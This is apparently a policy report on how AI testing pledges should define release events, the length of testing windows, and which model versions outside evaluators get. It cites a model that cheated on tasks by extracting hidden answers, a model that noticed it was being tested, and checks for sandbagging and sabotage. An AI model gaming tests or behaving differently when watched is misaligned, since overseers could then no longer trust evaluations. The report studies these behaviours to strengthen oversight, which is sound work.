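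**Vetting** is a good way to distinguish the two launches. Anthropic chose its partners and limited them to defensive cybersecurity, while Google let in anyone. The developer should check who the users are and what they will do with the model, because a contract alone is not enough when any public app can require users to accept terms of service. The Discord episode suggests that these checks should also cover contractors. But vetted access can continue indefinitely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that, by November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through standing programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, which made it a long-term product for a restricted market. If vetted access were exempt without a time limit, Mythos might never need a test.

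**The ability to withdraw access** does not distinguish a preview from general availability, because a developer can withdraw any model that stays on its own computers. Anthropic received the US directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and disabled both models for all customers the same day, according to its statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Withdrawing access also can't undo an attack or recover data that someone has already copied. The ability to withdraw is still a sensible condition for lighter treatment, because it rules out published weights.

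**Lowered safeguards** should make a limited preview more likely to require testing. Mythos 5 had a small, vetted audience, but Anthropic had lifted safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A pledge based only on audience size would require testing for Fable 5, which had more safeguards, and exempt Mythos 5, which was more dangerous.

This problem arose in September, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out. A promise to test "public releases" would not clearly have covered Mythos 5.1, even though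 it shared an underlying model with a product that anyone could buy.

### A shorter window before a limited preview

Vetting, a limit on numbers and unchanged safeguards work best together, along with an end date. A pledge could keep the first outside user as its release event but allow a shorter testing window before a limited preview, followed by a full window before wider access. To qualify for the shorter window, a preview might have to meet all of these conditions:

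- The developer has checked the identity and purpose of every organisation, and each organisation controls which individuals can use the model.
- The number of individual accounts stays below a stated limit.
- The model stays on computers where the developer can end any user's access.
- The users have the same safeguards as the future public version, unless testers have examined the weaker ones.
- The preview ends on a stated date, such as 90 days after it begins.

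A preview that failed any of the conditions for the short testing window would need the full window from the start. Testing in the short window would focus on the model's most dangerous abilities, the risk to users' own systems and the access controls. Testing in the full window would also cover the public product's filters.

If a pledge had set these windows at 10 and 30 days, testers would have needed Mythos Preview by 28 March and Fable 5, with its public safeguards, by 10 May. The first date looks feasible, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, although that version may have differed from the one the partners received. The preview also changed. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, which the British institute tested in May, completed the 32-step attack in six of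 ten attempts, up from three. A short test in March could not have covered that improvement.

Setting a separate, shorter testing window for previews makes a pledge longer and gives developers more definitions to dispute. A government that wants a simple rule could require the full window before any outside user except an evaluator gets access, and accept that some developers will drop their previews. The shorter window is worth adding if a pledge is meant to encourage launches like Glasswing, where delay also harms safety. Under either rule, whether a launch counts as a preview should not depend on what the developer calls it.

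### Published weights as a second release event

A developer may sell access to a model for months and then publish its weights. Under most of the definitions in the previous section, publishing the weights triggers no new testing requirement because the model has already been deployed or placed on the market, even though many of the tests from the first launch no longer apply.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. When someone asked Fable 5 for help in a blocked area of biology or cybersecurity, the system usually passed the request to Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. A test of Fable through its API therefore measured the model together with these protections. Anthropic has not published the weights of either model. If it published Fable's, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the protections and would have something much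 closer to Mythos.

Some earlier tests would still be useful. For parts of its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Such tests show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what it could do after an attacker had trained it further on material such as virology papers or hacking exercises.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to measure what a well-resourced attacker could do with them by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch in July 2025 for more safety tests, and the company published the weights on 5 August, less than a month later.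 OpenAI had not sold these models through its API first, so one testing window could cover the whole launch, but a developer could also run the same test on a model it already sells before publishing its weights.

A pledge should list weight publication as a separate release event. Suppose a developer opens its API on 1 March after 30 days of testing and publishes the weights on 1 September. If the pledge has only one release event, the developer does not have to test again. If publication is a second event with its own 30-day window, testers must have the exact files by 2 August and permission to train them further. They can skip the tests of the API's filters. If they already tried hostile training on the same weights in February, they may need only to check what has changed since, such as new tools that make the model more capable.

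Six months of public use is weak evidence that the model's faults have been found, because those users had the protected version. Developers have a stronger argument if other downloadable models are just as capable. OpenAI's researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them. A pledge could allow a shorter testing window when testers confirm that publication adds little to what anyone can already download.

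Tests have to finish before a developer publishes a model's weights. When Amazon researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back with another safeguard in less than three weeks. If the weights had been public, anyone could have kept using the old version.

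## Setting the number of days

The 10-day window suggested for limited previews would have given testers access to Mythos Preview from Saturday 28 March to Monday 6 April 2026, the day before its first partners got it. That period included two weekends and two public holidays in England, Good Friday and Easter Monday, so Britain's AI Security Institute would have had four ordinary working days.

Four days could be plenty for some kinds of test but useless for others, so a drafter choosing a number needs to know what testers do with the time and which parts of the work they can speed up.

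### What testers do with the time

Testers first have to get the model working with their own software. METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire. The developer has to prepare each of these, and the testers have to read or install it.

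The testers then adapt their tests. METR made only a small change to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's software normally used, so the model spent more tokens on each action. METR therefore raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had allowed. Creating a new kind of test takes much longer. METR rates most of its tasks by how long human contractors need to finish them, so someone has to spend ten hours doing a new ten-hour task before METR can use it.

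Testers also try to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak result may only mean that they set the model up badly. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and with a simpler one. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but the comparison was rough because METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks.

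METR then began the main runs, in which the model attempted 170 software tasks. From these it calculated the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. The first estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had found seven problematic tasks by reading many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint, and some of these tasks assumed tools the model didn't have. Excluding all seven raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also rescored by hand the attempts in which the model clearly cheated. Counting those as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes.

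None of this changed METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven months later, the same checks led METR to decide that it had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on its usual scaffold, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left those attempts out. A tester who reported the raw score without reading the runs could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20.

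Testers need time to report their results after the tests end. METR did both of its evaluations under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The developer also needs time to fix any faults, and testers need time to check the fix. After the US directive in June 2026, Fable 5 was offline for 12 full weekdays before it returned with another safeguard, although talks with the government may have taken up some of that time.

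More computing power mainly shortens the middle of this process. Testers can run many attempts side by side and repeat them quickly, although extra machines won't make a single long attempt finish sooner. AI can also do a first pass through the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

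Developers can offset some of this gain by limiting how fast testers may use a model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Google and xAI let outside evaluators send more requests than ordinary customers but still capped them. Under a tight enough cap, testers with a 20-day window could complete only a few days' worth of runs.

Designing a test, deciding whether an odd result matters and agreeing on the wording of a report still take people and calendar time. So do human uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. Having more chips doesn't reduce the hours the volunteers need.

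### What one, three and four weeks allow

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to match tasks to lengths of time. It is based on a review of published evaluation reports, standards and research, and on consultation with experts. It did not include an experiment comparing what similar teams found when given different lengths of time with a model, such as a week and a month.

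Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts and attacks and run public benchmarks to get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design new tests, build special scaffolds or repeat tests that failed. The review also lists access of less than a week among the arrangements in use. It doesn't separately judge what such access allows, but a team with four days can hardly do more than one with three weeks.

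With 20 business days or more, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat runs often enough for solid statistics. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reveal more hidden abilities. It should also produce fewer false alarms, which benefits developers.

They name three drawbacks of longer testing windows. The developer's staff have to oversee the work for longer, the launch may slip, and the model may change so much during testing that testers examine a different version from the one that goes on sale.

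The review assumes that the number of evaluators stays the same however long the window is, so part of the benefit it attributes to extra days comes from extra hours of expert work. A bigger team could do some of that work in less time. Deeper access can also make up for a short window. Testers who can see the probability the model gave to each possible next word need fewer samples for a precise result. But Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators usually need more time to make use of extra access.

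The boundary at 20 days is not very firm, even within the review. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days in one place as a long period that allows purpose-built tests, but elsewhere include it in their most basic level of access, which they describe as too short for such tests. METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also went well beyond the basic checks that the review expects in that time. METR had a large set of tasks ready and had tested GPT-5 three months earlier, so a team new to OpenAI's models would probably have got much less done.

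### The 20 business days in the EU's Code

The best-known number for testing time is in Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The appendix requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is.

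Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is a little stronger than the wording, which requires appropriate time and gives the number only as an example. The word "most" also allows for shorter and longer tests. A developer could defend a week for a standard set of computer-marked biology questions, while a new kind of trial with human volunteers might need three months. But a developer that gave every team five days for every risk would find it hard to justify treating all its tests as exceptions.

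The figure applies to the evaluations in a full risk assessment, whether the developer's own staff or outsiders run them, but not to the lighter checks that developers run at intervals during training. A developer can skip outside evaluators if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if an adequate search finds no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, a period separate from the testing time.

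The appendix doesn't say when the 20 days must fall, but the first full assessment has to be complete before the model goes on the EU market. A developer may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so some of the testing may be months old by then. When a major change later triggers another full assessment, customers may already have the model during the testing.

The 20 days also cover designing tests as well as running them, and the Code lists access as a separate requirement, so the figure does not mean 20 days of access. A developer could argue that a team that spent its first week writing tests, before the model arrived, had used five of its 20 days. A testing pledge that uses this figure should specify that the days count from when testers can use the model.

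### Access times in 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects statements from developers' system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is from Charnock and colleagues, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic's system card, and the one for Mythos 5.1 is based on Ticong's report. SecureBio is a group that studies biological risks.

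| Model and launch | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
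| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | None before release |

These are only the cases with published figures, so they may not be typical. No row clearly reaches 20 business days. The closest is GPT-5, where the count depends on the end date used. METR got its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were 20 business days from the handover through the day before release, but only 17 through the day of the preliminary results. It is unclear whether METR had access for the whole period.

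The testing period for Claude Opus 4.5 is also ambiguous. Anthropic says the institute's testing began on 13 November and lasted eight days. If those were calendar days, testing ended on 20 November, leaving one business day before the launch on Monday 24 November; if they were working days, it ended on launch day.

Some companies report longer periods. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to report the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before deployment. OpenAI answered two to three weeks, Google three to five, and xAI more than five. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, which xAI's answer contradicts. But xAI didn't name the evaluators, so outsiders can't check its answer with them.

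The deepest access Google reported was to Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview 05-06", a version from May 2025. The public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March, so some of Google's testing "before deployment" may have come after the first public launch.

There is little information on how long testers had access to the newest models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from 22 September 2026 but does not give the access time, and neither does METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. These reports don't show whether testers now get more time than they did in April.

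Claude Opus 4.6 is the most useful case in the table, because two outside groups had only a few days with it and got very different results. The AI Security Institute spent three working days on the narrow question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It compared the model with two earlier ones on a set of tasks and found no sabotage. It also found that the new model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, down from about 60% for its predecessors. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could have missed very rare sabotage.

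Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo decided that it would need substantial new experiments, which would take a long time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, at most eight business days after the second checkpoint arrived.

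A few days were enough for the institute to answer a question it had prepared for, but Apollo needed longer to deal with a surprise, which is when the public most needs an outside tester.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The table begins around when testers complained publicly about having less time to test. The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* takes the word "reckless" from a current tester, who said this was the time to be more cautious.

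OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Testing time probably did fall from months to days for some testers, but that comparison overstates the general change. METR had 15 days or more with o3, the model the story was mainly about. The longer periods for older models also involved a different kind of testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and experts attacked successive versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before it came out. Nobody has published how long each person had access. An expert who tries a few versions over several months may do less work than a full-time team does in three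 weeks.

OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, because automation does make running tests and some of the checking faster. But it doesn't address the article's most specific complaint. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could train its models further for misuse, such as making biological weapons, and the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. These tests require specially prepared data and outside experts, and much of that is the work automation helps with least.

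### How many days of testing a window contains

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, before subtracting public holidays. Four full weeks account for 20, and the remaining two days add between zero and two, depending on the day the period starts.

The number of business days in a 30-calendar-day pledge depends on the launch date. If a developer plans to launch on Monday 1 March 2027, testers get the model on Saturday 30 January and have 20 business days, or 19 if they take the American holiday on 15 February. If the developer moves the launch to Wednesday 3 March, testers get the model on Monday 1 February and have 22 business days, or 21 with the holiday.

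Some of those days go to other work. The assumed times are two business days for set-up, three for the report and the developer's review of it, and five for repairs and retesting. The last figure is hard to estimate. METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 came three full business days before release, while Fable 5 was offline for 12 weekdays.

| Window | Business days | Left for testing after set-up and report | Left for testing after repairs too |
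|---|---|---|---|
| 7 calendar days | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 calendar days | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 21 calendar days | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 calendar days | 20 to 22 | 15 to 17 | 10 to 12 |
| 42 calendar days | 30 | 25 | 20 |

A one-week window works only if set-up takes hours, the report is a few paragraphs and the testers find nothing that needs fixing. Several tests in the previous table must have gone roughly like that.

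On these assumptions, a 30-day pledge would leave about two weeks for testing, even though it sounds similar to the EU's figure. Charnock and colleagues would expect a typical team to find mainly obvious problems in that time. A pledge would need 38 to 40 calendar days to cover the Code's 20 business days for preparing, running and analysing tests, plus eight more business days for the report and repairs.

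Preparation can save some of this time. Testers and developers can sign contracts, set up accounts and try out the software on an older model before the testing period starts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators and that both sides use a common standard, so they spend less time negotiating terms. Testers can also report serious findings as soon as they have them, so developers can start repairs while other tests are still running. But if a fault turns up on the last day, there is no time to fix it unless the developer postpones the launch.

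### A fixed minimum or a flexible window

Developers have good reasons to dislike a long fixed minimum for testing. They release models often, and each delay gives rivals a chance to launch first. Anthropic opened Fable 5.1 to the public 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 less than ten weeks after that. A testing window of 20 business days takes four weeks, about 40% of the shorter gap. Some of that time can overlap with other launch preparations, but not all of it, because testers need a nearly finished model. A new version may also be safer than the one already on sale, in which case the delay keeps customers on the less safe one.

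A long minimum would also strain evaluators. METR published six evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025. If one team had done them one after another, at 20 business days each, they would have taken 120 business days, nearly half a working year.

Evaluators argue that they can't plan for what they haven't yet seen. Apollo learned that its existing tests would prove little only after it had access to Opus 4.6, and METR discovered through testing how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A testing window just long enough for the planned tests leaves no time to investigate such findings.

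A developer that promises "adequate time" usually decides what is adequate, because it controls both the access and the launch date. The wording seems to satisfy both sides because they can agree on three days for a small question and two months for a large one, but it also makes a broken promise nearly impossible to prove. Apollo couldn't reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6 in the time it had, yet Anthropic could fairly answer that the institute had done its tests in three days.

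A fixed minimum is easy to check by counting days. It also weakens the objection that a developer giving testers four weeks will lose ground to a rival giving them one, since both must meet the same minimum. But the rule binds only developers that sign the pledge, so others could still launch sooner. It also sets the same minimum testing time for a small update as for a new generation of models.

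One attractive option is a testing window that grows with a model's capability or novelty. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that miclchen quotes, takes this approach and says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel" systems. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that a shorter window can be enough for a modest update. After two weeks, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

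Someone has to decide how novel a model is before anyone has tested it properly, and a developer in a hurry will tend to call its model an update. A testing pledge could adapt the EU Code's rule for when developers may skip outside evaluators. Under that rule, the new model must score no higher than a fully assessed model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. A pledge could give models that meet these conditions a short testing window instead of none. Few flagship models would qualify, since developers build them to score higher.

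A workable compromise would be to give testers at least 20 business days with any new model, or perhaps 10 if the model passes this comparison. Testers could ask for a fixed extension, say 10 more business days, if they explained in writing what they had found and why they couldn't resolve it in time. Apollo could have used such a right in January 2026, and METR in June. Fixing the length of the extension would give developers a launch date they could rely on, and testers would have to justify the request because they could nearly always use another two weeks.

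## Fixing which version of the model is tested

SecureBio, the biological-risk group, received OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), access began on 26 October, and OpenAI sent updated settings, meant for the launch, on 6 November, 11 days before release. The underlying checkpoint stayed the same, but the safeguards changed. If OpenAI had promised at least 20 days of access, it would have kept a promise that covered the checkpoint but broken one that covered the launch settings.

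While outsiders test a model, developers keep training it, adjusting its filters and rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. A longer testing window can therefore widen the gap between the version tested and the version launched. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 June and expects to finish training on 24 May. If testers get one week, they can test the finished model. If they get 30 days, they have to start on 2 May with a version that lacks the last three weeks of training, unless the developer delays the launch.

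### Four ways to choose the version

The easiest rule for developers is to let testers have **any recent checkpoint**. Testing can then run alongside training, which leaves more time to act on the results. Four weeks with a nearly finished model may also be more useful than three days with the finished one, provided the results leave a wide safety margin. The right margin is hard to set because capabilities can change between checkpoints. For example, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step attack twice as often as the one the institute had tested before. An early checkpoint is also a poor guide to what the finished model will refuse, because developers do much of the refusal training late.

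**A near-final candidate** is a version that the developer would be willing to sell if testers found nothing wrong. Its abilities should be close to the final product's, with only small fixes left to make, so the developer has to finish most of the training before the testing window opens. The weakness is that the developer usually gets to decide what "near" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework under which staff "typically" repeat evaluations as a model "nears or completes training". The company could follow that wording without ever testing the finished model.

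Under **a freeze**, the developer hands over a candidate and then sells exactly that version, so the test results describe the product on sale, apart from whatever the testers missed. The freeze has to cover the filters and system prompt as well as the weights, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The developer can still train a copy for its next release, but the freeze delays improvements, including some that would make the model safer. If testers find a fault during a strict freeze, the developer must either sell the faulty version or restart the testing window.

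The remaining option is to run the long tests on a near-final candidate and then **repeat a short set of tests after each change**, finishing with the version that goes on sale. If the short set takes two days, three late changes add about six days of testing, much of it automated. This takes less time than restarting the testing window after each change. However, the short set can detect changes only in what it measures.

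*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that could form part of the short set. Researchers take real conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off before the model's reply, and have the new candidate write the reply. An automated auditor looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers estimate how often each kind will occur after release. They later repeat the measurements on real traffic to check the estimates. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it may miss problems that build up over a long conversation or depend on the state of the model's tools. A sample of ordinary conversations may also contain few expert attackers.

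For most launches, the best rule combines these options. The testing window opens with a near-final candidate. The developer may repair faults, but testers repeat the short set of tests after each repair, and the developer changes nothing in the last five business days. SecureBio had about that long between receiving the launch settings for GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report on 13 November. If a late change makes the model noticeably better at something dangerous, the full window should start again.

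### The checkpoint allegation against OpenAI

In an April 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI's shorter testing times, former staff also said the company tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes one former technical employee, who called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

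OpenAI had disclosed one such difference four months earlier. *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of the system card for its o1 model, lists results from a "near-final" checkpoint and from the version released on 5 December 2024. Between the two versions, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and requested formats better, without changing the base model. The company decided that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied.

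The blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the data did not reflect either the o1 model that OpenAI released or its more expensive version, o1 pro. OpenAI's decision was defensible for biology questions, because a little practice at following instructions teaches a model few new facts. It was riskier for hacking tests, in which a model may fail because it types a command in the wrong format. Better formatting could turn some of those failures into successes.

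A released version can also be weaker than the one tested. In December 2024, OpenAI showed results for o3, the main subject of the Financial Times article. After o3 launched in April 2025, ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, said that every released version was smaller than the one it had measured. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the product for speed and everyday use. These were tests of general ability, so they don't contradict OpenAI's reply about its safety tests, but they show that a model can change a great deal in four months while keeping its name.

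OpenAI's reply may well have been true, but "nearly identical" is too vague for outsiders to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would require a company to disclose whether any tested version was the final one. If none was, the company would have to estimate, in words or numbers, how much the tested and final versions differed in ability.

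### The versions that testers received in 2025 and 2026

System cards and evaluators' reports now often identify the version tested, though not always in much detail. The entries for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5 come from statements that miclchen collected.

| Model and launch | Tester | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI | Several checkpoints |
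| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and a version without safeguards |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Outside evaluators | Versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | One checkpoint with several safeguard settings |

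The reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that OpenAI has become more willing to give outsiders its final or near-final models, though two cases are weak evidence of a general change. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Anthropic used the final snapshots for its own tests unless noted otherwise.

Even if testers use the right checkpoint, the published score may come from conditions that ordinary customers don't have. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI achieves its benchmark numbers under the best possible conditions, and that the models tested may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

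### Why testers need versions with and without safeguards

If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. So testers also ask for a version that doesn't refuse, called "helpful-only" or "railfree". They use it to measure what the model can do, and so the harm that could follow if someone stole the weights or got past the protections. They use the released version to measure how hard the protections make it for a user to get the same help.

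SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness that a team with only the finished product would have missed. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, every version with full production safeguards refused to help. With the outer filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused, so those filters had accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

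Conversely, tests run without safeguards can easily make a product look riskier than it is. The AI Security Institute turned off the cyber safeguards when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies to customers' requests, so the result describes the model rather than the product.

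*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only in versions with safeguards, even though its cloud customers could train the model further and remove the safeguards.

A pledge also has to define "without safeguards". Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1. For a test of covert influence campaigns, the company used a third version, a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. Evaluators need a helpful-only version to measure ability, and it should come from the same checkpoint as the product. Otherwise a difference between the two could be due to training rather than safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator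 could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack, so these versions also need tight security.

The EU's Code deals with this by defining "model" broadly. In the European Commission's text, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including:

- the most advanced versions;
- the same versions with few or no safeguards; and
- the versions that many people use.

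The last group matters because a small, cheap version in a free app may have modest abilities but reach far more people, so a weakness in its safeguards could do more damage.

Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code requires developers to leave a safety margin for improvements in ability after the assessment, but does not explicitly require them to give evaluators the exact checkpoint that goes on sale. This handles small late changes sensibly, but a pledge that relies on a margin should require the developer to state it before testing begins, so that the developer cannot decide afterwards that whatever gap remains is wide enough.

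### When a change requires new tests

The same problem continues after launch, because developers often update models that customers already use. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, so two companies can treat the same change differently and both comply. As with a first launch, the act requires developers to publish a report but sets no minimum testing period.

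Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must update its report on a model if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a new full risk assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

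The two rules give different answers for some common updates.

| Change | New report in California? | New assessment under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Probably not | Only if it materially weakens the case that the model is safe |
| New tool, such as web search | Unclear, because the weights stay the same | Yes, if the tool has that effect |
| More thinking time for each answer | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes, if the extra time has that effect |
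| Further training | Yes, if it is substantial under the developer's criteria | Yes, if the training has that effect |
| Silent update | Depends on what changed | Depends on what changed |

The Code lists new tools, further training and extra computing power when the model runs as examples of material changes to a model, so a developer can't dismiss them just because the model has kept its name.

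A new **system prompt** can affect safety more than its light legal treatment suggests. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Removing those instructions would take only a few minutes and could undo the improvement. Testers should repeat the refusal tests on the product, but they can usually skip the long ability tests, because a few paragraphs of instructions add little to what a model knows about biology.

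When a model gets a new **tool**, testers should repeat the tasks that the tool could help with. A model that can't run code may fail a hacking task that it would complete if it could run its programs. Testers should also check whether hostile text that arrives through the tool can take control of the model.

**More thinking time** can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it gave ChatGPT's paying users a slider to choose how much effort the model spends on an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company measured ability at the highest effort and safety at the lowest, because most people use the lowest. Testing at the highest effort is a good way to find the upper limit of the model's ability, but the safety scores don't show how the model behaves at higher effort, so testers should run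 at least some refusal tests there too.

Developers sometimes publish nothing about the more powerful version. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 forum post, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, and it described a catastrophe as highly unlikely, largely because of the company's filters.

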